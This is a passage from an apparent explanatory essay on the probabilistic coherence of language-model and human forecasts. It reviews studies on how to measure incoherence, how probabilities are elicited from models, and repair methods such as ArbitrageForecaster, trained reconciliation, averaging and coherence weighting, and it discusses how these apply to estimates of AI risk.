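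The models in Potash's study were about equally close to coherent when the prompt supplied every number and the problem was a short calculation. They did worst on claims with several parts and verbal evidence, such as "most sources are careful", where the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku. Arguments about AI risk are much more like these questions than like questions about stock returns, because they join several claims and rest on mostly verbal evidence.

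### How the probability is read out

A language model's coherence also depends on how researchers obtain probabilities from it. In September 2026, Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, in two ways. They asked it to write down a probability, and they measured the probability it assigned to "yes" rather than "no" as the first word of its answer. The questions concerned 160 short texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels. For every label, they asked both whether it applied and whether it did not.

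The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The sums of the written probabilities missed by 0.122 on average and tended to be too high. The sums of the first-word probabilities missed by 0.293 and tended to be too low. In 196 of 480 pairs, the first-word method rejected both the statement and its negation. The size and direction of the measured incoherence therefore depended heavily on the method.

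The researchers compared both with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Jev missed by 0.064, about five times what its random variation between identical requests would produce. It did worse on a harder check, where its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Its most probable label matched the reference answer for 64% of the texts, compared with 56% for Qwen's first-word method. This is consistent with the view that more coherent answers are more accurate, but the two systems differ in too many other ways for one comparison to be much evidence.

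Li and colleagues found that Jev's answers differed by 0.060 on average between "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same thing when exactly one label applies. This difference is about as large as Jev's error on negation, so part of that error may come from sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues did not test ordinary paraphrases.

Researchers can also read a probability from a model's internal states with a probe, a small classifier trained on statements they have labelled true or false. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) applies probes to twelve models, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The probabilities were fairly close to coherent, with a median distance of 0.015 to 0.062 depending on the subject. However, some of the coherence may come from the probes, because they were trained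 on correct labels. The paper also allows a third category for statements that are neither true nor false, so its distances aren't comparable with the other measures.

Anyone who publishes a coherence score for a language model should therefore also report how they obtained the probabilities. For an argument map, they should test the written probability, because that is the number readers will see.

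### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

The measured links between coherence and accuracy come from questions with known answers: events that resolved within months, stock returns the next day, and invented puzzles. An estimate of AI risk by 2100 can't yet be compared with an outcome, and the link may not hold for such estimates.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single trading days 2, 5 and 10 years ahead. The arbitrage profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, compared with 0.0021 for the next day. By this measure, incoherence was three to four times as high for the distant dates, but it didn't grow between 2 years and 10. The prompt for these dates was longer and more complicated, since it asked the model to assume that the company would still be listed. The increase may have come from the wording rather than the distance in time.

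Nothing is known yet about the accuracy of these forecasts. The first two-year targets fall in the second half of 2027, when we can check whether the less coherent forecasts were also less accurate. But the comparison would be on daily stock returns, where the best and worst models are hard to tell apart.

Paleka and colleagues built a benchmark that covers more subjects. GPT-4o wrote questions about politics, science, economics and other topics that will resolve no later than 2028, and the researchers turned 900 of them into 3,000 groups of logically related questions. Anyone can measure a forecaster's coherence on these groups today and its accuracy when the questions resolve.

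The link between coherence and accuracy may be weaker for AI risk. If the two go together mainly because larger, better-trained models have more of both, the correlation is little help in comparing two human experts of similar ability who disagree about AI. Many published estimates are also coherent by construction, because their authors calculated the conclusion's probability from those of the premises. Eight of the nine reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave totals close to the product of their premise probabilities, but those totals ranged from two in ten million to 30%, so coherence can't explain differences in accuracy among those eight.

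A convincing test would start with forecasters, both people and models, who have similar records on ordinary short-term questions. Each would give separate credences in related claims about AI that will resolve within a few years, such as whether a government will pass a certain law or whether an AI system will cause damage above a certain amount. The researchers would reword each question to remove noise and record the incoherence that persisted. They would then measure accuracy on other AI questions, once those resolved, because incoherence within a group of credences is arithmetically linked to errors in that same group.

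If the more incoherent forecasters did worse on those other questions, a failed check would be a reason to trust someone's views on AI less. If they did no worse, the correlations found so far would mostly reflect general ability, and a failed check would mean only that some numbers on that map need changing. Reliably detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 forecasters, several times as many as any of these comparisons between models has included.

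## Whether removing incoherence improves an estimate

More coherent models tend to be more accurate, but general ability could explain both. A more direct test is to remove the incoherence from one forecaster's answers and score them again. The theorem on Brier scores shows that moving the answers to the nearest coherent set always improves their total score. The improvement is often very small, though, and any single answer may get worse. Researchers have tried repairs that range from simple arithmetic to training a second model. Several remove nearly all the incoherence, but their effects on accuracy differ widely.

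### ArbitrageForecaster

In 2024 Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives a party a 0.5 probability of winning an election. ArbitrageForecaster writes a related question, such as whether the party will fail to win, and asks GPT-4o-mini for that probability separately. An answer of 0.6 would conflict with the first answer. ArbitrageForecaster then uses the calculation behind the arbitrage metric to find the coherent prices that would give a bettor the largest guaranteed profit. For a claim and its negation, this means averaging the direct answer, 0.5, with the 0.4 implied by the negation, on the log-odds scale. ArbitrageForecaster returns the result, about 0.45, as its forecast.

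The repaired forecasts can still conflict, because ArbitrageForecaster writes a new related question for each question it answers. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The repaired answers to the question and its paraphrase are then about 0.55 and 0.65, still 0.1 apart. Paleka and colleagues therefore repeated the repair, starting each round from the previous round's forecasts. They proved that the conflict disappears if the forecasts settle at values between 0 and 1 as the rounds continue.

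One round of repair using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated that, even with a cheap model, one round would cost 2 cents per question and four rounds would cost $2,500. They tested repairs based on only three of the checks. The table shows average violations on the arbitrage metric and Brier scores after four repairs, for the questions from news articles.

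| Checks used for the repair | Violation of those checks | Violation of Cond | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

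Every repair reduced violations of the checks it used. But the repair based on negation doubled the violation of Cond, the chain-rule check, and made the forecasts less accurate.

A likely reason is that models forecast worse when a question is negated. A coherent forecaster gets the same Brier score (mean squared error) on claims as on their negations, so any difference comes from incoherence. In Yuan and colleagues' data from a newer model, GPT-5.1, the Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations. If GPT-4o-mini has the same weakness, averaging in its answers to negated questions makes its forecasts worse.

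The repair based on ExpEvidence is closest to what an argument map does, because it uses the law of total probability to recalculate a forecast from a related event. It reduced the average violation of all ten checks and slightly improved the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues did not take this as clear evidence that the method improves accuracy. They suggest comparing it with a model that only reasons about the same related events before answering, since that might help just as much.

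### Training a model to reconcile forecasts

Yuan and colleagues' repair method uses the forecaster's reasoning as well as its probabilities. The forecaster, GPT-5.1 with web search, could use only sources published before each question and could not use prediction markets. For every question, it gave a probability, a brief explanation, points for and against, and the main uncertainties. It did the same, separately, for the negation, the alternatives and the chain of increasingly general events that Claude Opus 4.7 had written for that question. Each question and its related questions formed a cluster of about seven. The researchers then trained a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to take a whole cluster as input, including the reasoning, and forecast each question again.

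Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss with three parts:

loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × distance from the first forecasts + 0.33 × violations

The Brier score rewards accuracy on only the original questions, because the researchers had no recorded outcomes for most of the related ones. The distance is the mean squared difference between the new forecasts and GPT-5.1's. Including it discourages changes that improve neither accuracy nor consistency.

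The penalties for violations are averaged over the groups of related questions. For a claim and its negation, or a set of alternatives, the penalty is the squared difference between the sum of the probabilities and 1. If a claim and its negation are both given 0.6, the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. For a chain of nested events, the penalty is five times the amount by which a narrower event's probability exceeds a broader one's. If a candidate is given a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%, the penalty is 5 × 0.10 = 0.5.

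The questions came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws on prediction markets and on datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. Yuan and colleagues trained on questions released between March 2025 and February 2026 that had resolved before March 2026. They tested on 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions released between 10 May and 5 July 2026, and gave the two kinds equal weight. The test questions appeared after both models' training data ended. The table shows the average of three training runs.

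| Measure | GPT-5.1 | After reconciliation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.138 | −9.3% |
| Squared error on negations | 0.047 | 0.005 | −89% |
| Squared error on sets of alternatives | 0.224 | 0.022 | −90% |
| Violation of chains | 0.019 | 0.003 | −83% |

The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1, and the typical deviation from that total fell from about 22 percentage points to 7. The Brier score on negated questions improved by 20%, to 0.141, which almost closed the gap with the original questions.

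Yuan and colleagues compared this with simpler repairs of the same forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Repair | Brier score | Violations on negations and alternatives | Violations of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs of GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Pulling forecasts towards the cluster's average | −0.9% | −3% | −24% |
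| Pushing forecasts away from 50% | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Projection, which replaces the forecasts with the nearest coherent ones, left no violations but was far less accurate than the trained model. GPT-5.1 also removed every violation when given the questions, the first forecasts and a list of the constraints, but it made the forecasts worse. The researchers instructed it not to make arbitrary adjustments just to force consistency. It may have made such adjustments anyway, because it had none of the reasoning behind the first forecasts.

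### How projection can spoil a correct number

Yuan and colleagues use the election forecasts to explain the weakness of projection. The forecasts give a candidate a 0.40 probability of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 probability of winning by at least 5%. The second probability shouldn't be higher than the first, because a candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. Projection moves both to 0.45. Whether this makes each forecast more accurate depends on the correct probabilities, which nobody observes. The table gives the squared distance from the correct probability before and after projection in two possible cases.

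| Correct probabilities | Error on "at least 1%" | Error on "at least 5%" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.0100 → 0.0025 | 0.0100 → 0.0025 | 0.0200 → 0.0050 |
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 0 → 0.0025 | 0.0400 → 0.0225 | 0.0400 → 0.0250 |

In the bottom row, the forecast for "at least 1%" was exactly right, and projection made it less accurate. The total still improved, as the theorem guarantees, because the other forecast improved by more than this one worsened. A reader who cares only about whether the candidate wins by at least 1% therefore gets a worse forecast.

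The same thing can happen in a real test. The guarantee covers all the questions in a cluster together, but Yuan and colleagues calculated the Brier score from the original question alone. If GPT-5.1's answer to the original question was better than its answers to the related ones, projection would often have moved it towards the worse answers.

Projection can account for differences in reliability if someone supplies weights. Suppose the 0.40 comes from good polls and deserves nine times as much weight as the 0.50. With errors weighted in that proportion, the nearest coherent pair is 0.41 and 0.41, so a correct 0.40 hardly changes. The guarantee then applies to the weighted total. But the weights have to come from a judgement about the evidence, because two conflicting numbers don't show which is better supported.

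When ArbitrageForecaster applies several checks in turn, it gives the current forecast more weight at each step because that forecast already combines several answers. This stops the last check from dominating, but the weights don't reflect how good the answers were.

### Where the gain in accuracy came from

The trained model improved both coherence and accuracy. To test whether one improvement caused the other, Yuan and colleagues removed one component at a time.

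| Version | Brier score | Violations on negations and alternatives | Violations of chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for violations | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| GPT-5.1 without further training, in place of the trained model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| No written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |

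The model trained without a penalty for violations was just as accurate as the full method, although its forecasts were much less coherent. The model given ten runs of one question, and no related questions, was also about as accurate. Neither model's accuracy differed from the full method's by a statistically significant amount.

Without the written reasoning, violations still fell by about 80%, but most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. The remaining gain of 2.7% is almost the same as the 2.8% from projection, which also uses only the numbers. In this experiment, making forecasts coherent without considering the reasons behind them improved the Brier score by less than 3%.

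Yuan and colleagues conclude that all three ingredients are necessary to improve accuracy and consistency at once, which fits their results. For accuracy alone, the reasoning mattered most. It may help because separate runs find different evidence. One forecast in a cluster might rest on national polls and another on a candidate's trouble within their party, and a model that has both explanations can use both, even if the two numbers agree.

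These results don't show that related questions are useless. The version without the penalty still included them, and the version without related questions had ten explanations of the original question instead. Isolating their effect would require comparing seven related questions with seven runs of one question, keeping the penalty and everything else the same.

### Averaging and asking questions together

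Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 gained 6.6%, and the trained model's lead over that average was not statistically significant. Averaging doesn't need related questions, training or outcomes. The average forecast's Brier score is also guaranteed to be no worse than the mean of the runs' Brier scores. For example, if three runs give 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, the Brier score of their average, 0.15, is about 0.012 lower (better) than the mean of their scores, whether or not the event happens.

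Averaging can remove only the incoherence that comes from random variation. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them removes 90% of the random squared error. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, averaging reduced the squared error on negations by 76%, which suggests that about 85% of that error was random. It reduced the error on sets of alternatives by only 21%, so about three-quarters of that error would have remained however many runs they averaged.

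Averaging helped GPT-OSS-120B only a little in the stock-return tests by Andrews and Sarkar, because its answers hardly varied between runs. The difference from GPT-5.1 probably comes from the tasks. GPT-5.1 could search the web and might find different articles on each run, while GPT-OSS-120B always had the same 60 past returns.

Asking GPT-OSS-120B all fourteen questions in a single query worked much better and removed nearly all the incoherence in its answers. The model may have assessed the stock better, or it may only have made the visible numbers add up.

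The results of the two-question queries favour the arithmetic explanation. If adding a second question made the model analyse the stock more carefully, even a loosely related question should have helped a little, but such questions made the answers less coherent. Only pairing an event with its complement helped, and those two probabilities obviously have to sum to 1.

GPT-5.1's attempt to reconcile its forecasts supports the same conclusion. When it was given all the related questions together, it made its forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. However, the instructions listed the constraints, so this doesn't show what GPT-5.1 would do if it answered the questions together without that list.

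Accuracy would be a better test. Andrews and Sarkar's published comparison covers only incoherence, but they know what the stocks did the next day, so they could check whether the joint answers were more accurate than the separate ones. GPT-OSS-120B would be a poor choice for this because it had so little incoherence to remove. Mistral Small 3.2 would have more room to improve, since its arbitrage profit was about a hundred times as high. After the joint query, the researchers could also ask new questions about the same stocks in separate sessions that include the model's notes but not its numbers. If the joint query had improved the model's judgement, those answers should be more accurate too.

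### Weighting coherent people more

Psychologists have corrected human estimates by adjusting each person's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, and by giving more weight in a group average to people who needed less correction. Both methods require only that each person answer at least two logically related questions.

Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, weighted people by measures of their likely credibility when combining nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. This produced significantly more accurate forecasts than coherent adjustment alone. Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, tested the approach on probabilities derived from relative judgements, such as how many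 times more likely one event is than another.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Mandel and colleagues, 2013), helps explain why weighting works. In it, 58 students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. For example, the statements on one topic were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either of them was. Some students rated all four statements on a topic in a row. Others rated one statement from every topic before rating a second from any topic, so about 60 other questions separated related statements.

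Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed these answers. They first made each student's probabilities coherent, so that any further gain would come from weighting some students more than others. One of their methods ranks the students by coherence and gives each a weight of 1 divided by their rank. In a group of three, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the most coherent student has about 55% of the influence. Raising the weights to the tenth power gives that student more than 99.9%.

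This weighting reduced the average distance from the truth by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. That figure is the best result from many combinations of formula, weighting strength and group size, for simulated groups of 100 drawn with repetition from about 30 students. The distance measure also favours weighting. The truth about a fact is always 0 or 1, so an equal average is exactly as far from it as the students' estimates are on average. A Brier score would show more benefit from equal averaging.

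Weighting worked better when other questions separated the related statements. Collins and colleagues explain that someone who knows who walked on the moon first will answer correctly each time and so be coherent, while someone who is guessing will find it hard to stay coherent after 60 other questions. If the related statements appear together, the guesser can make the probabilities add up without knowing the answer. This supports asking a model related questions in separate sessions to find out how reliable its answers are, even though a joint query would give more coherent answers.

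Coherence on one topic was a poor guide to accuracy on others. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their average coherence on the 59 other topics, the improvement was small and inconsistent, and it almost vanished if the students had rated related statements in a row. Coherence therefore seems to have been more a sign of knowing a particular fact than of good judgment in general. Even on the same topic, it was a misleading sign of accuracy for students who were certain of a wrong answer. The strongest weights gave the lowest error on average, but they occasionally gave nearly all the influence to one of these students.

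Collins and colleagues also studied 2,858 people who had to calculate probabilities about two species of turtle on a fictional island. The task supplied some of the probabilities and Bayes' rule determined the rest, so a coherent answer was usually correct. Weighting again reduced the error, but the error began to rise once the weighting passed a certain strength.

Neither explanation applies easily to AI risk. Nobody knows the answer as some students knew about Armstrong, and nobody supplies the correct premises, as happened in the turtle task. Weighting by coherence could even favour the wrong people. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers would count as almost perfectly coherent, however much their totals differed, because each total matched the product of the reviewer's premise probabilities. Kokotajlo's total was well above his product, so a program that treated each product as the exact probability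 of the conclusion would give him almost no influence. But he may simply have counted catastrophes that the premises leave out.

### Training without outcomes

Some researchers train models to be more coherent without giving them the actual outcomes. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, did this with small language models trained only on an artificial language. Its sentences order 200 objects, as "a is smaller than b" does. To measure a model's credence, they hid the relation word and recorded the probability the model gave to each possible word.

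The models had learned from consistent texts, but their credences were incoherent. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, an earlier paper on the same kind of model, suggests that this happens because a model tends to follow the proportion of texts that contain each sentence, which can produce contradictions even if every text is consistent. Suppose one author ranks three objects a, b, c from smallest to largest, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three authors say that a is smaller than b, two that b is smaller than c, and two that c is smaller than a, so a model that accepts each majority view contradicts itself.

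In this example, probabilities of 2/3 for each of the three claims would pass a coherence check, because they result from giving the three orders equal probability. The contradiction appears only when the model treats every claim with a probability above 1/2 as true. Incoherent probabilities can arise when texts state some claims but leave out what follows from them. The earlier paper found that such gaps in the training texts made the models' beliefs more inconsistent.

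Betz and Richardson then had each model generate texts that expressed its current beliefs and trained it further on those texts. Its credences gradually became more coherent. When they introduced a new fact, further training of this kind also helped the model adjust its related credences. The earlier paper reports that models became more definite as they became more coherent, so they did not become consistent by giving up their beliefs, as a model that moved every credence to 50% would.

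This shows that a model can resolve many of its own contradictions without help, but not that it resolves them correctly, since the objects exist only in the artificial texts and the study mainly measures coherence. If a model's texts about AI consistently exaggerated a danger, training on them could reinforce the exaggeration.

Training on the arbitrage profit would not need outcomes either. Andrews and Sarkar add that the profit may be a less noisy reward than one estimated by another model, because a linear program calculates it exactly. They also point to repairs that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) and Matta and colleagues (2026) proposed for Dutch books and similar vulnerabilities.

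### Repairs for estimates of AI risk

The most accurate method that Yuan and colleagues tested learned from questions with known outcomes. Nobody can train a model this way on whether AI destroys humanity by 2070. Without outcomes, the loss loses its Brier score and includes only the distance from the first forecasts and the coherence violations. A model that minimises these makes small changes that remove most of the conflict. Projection does roughly the same, and it improved accuracy by only 2.8%.

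A developer could instead train the model on ordinary questions and then apply it to AI risk. But every training question resolved within a year of its release, and habits that work over such periods may fail over decades. For example, a model might learn to trust explanations based on how little has changed recently, which often helps in forecasting next month's interest rates but could mislead it about a fast-changing technology. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether their method works on distant events.

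Two repairs that can be made without knowing the outcomes improved scores more than projection did. Averaging ten runs gave a 6.6% improvement, and having GPT-5.1 reconsider its forecasts with the reasoning in view gave 5.8%. For any question, including one about AI risk in 2100, an average is guaranteed to score at least as well as its members do on average. But averaging doesn't correct an error that all the runs share, such as an assumption about how fast AI will improve.

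People can also use the written reasons to decide which probability to change. In the missile example, the direct estimate of a mistaken launch was 0.10 and the premises implied at least 0.16. Projection would put both at 0.13, whatever the evidence. Suppose the author based the 0.10 on decades without a mistaken launch, and based the premises on a government's plan to let an AI system fire without approval. Humans approved every launch during those decades, so the record is weak evidence about a country that no longer requires approval. The author has a reason to raise the 0.10 to 0.16 or above. If the plan were only a rumour, it would be better to lower the probability that the country removes human approval.
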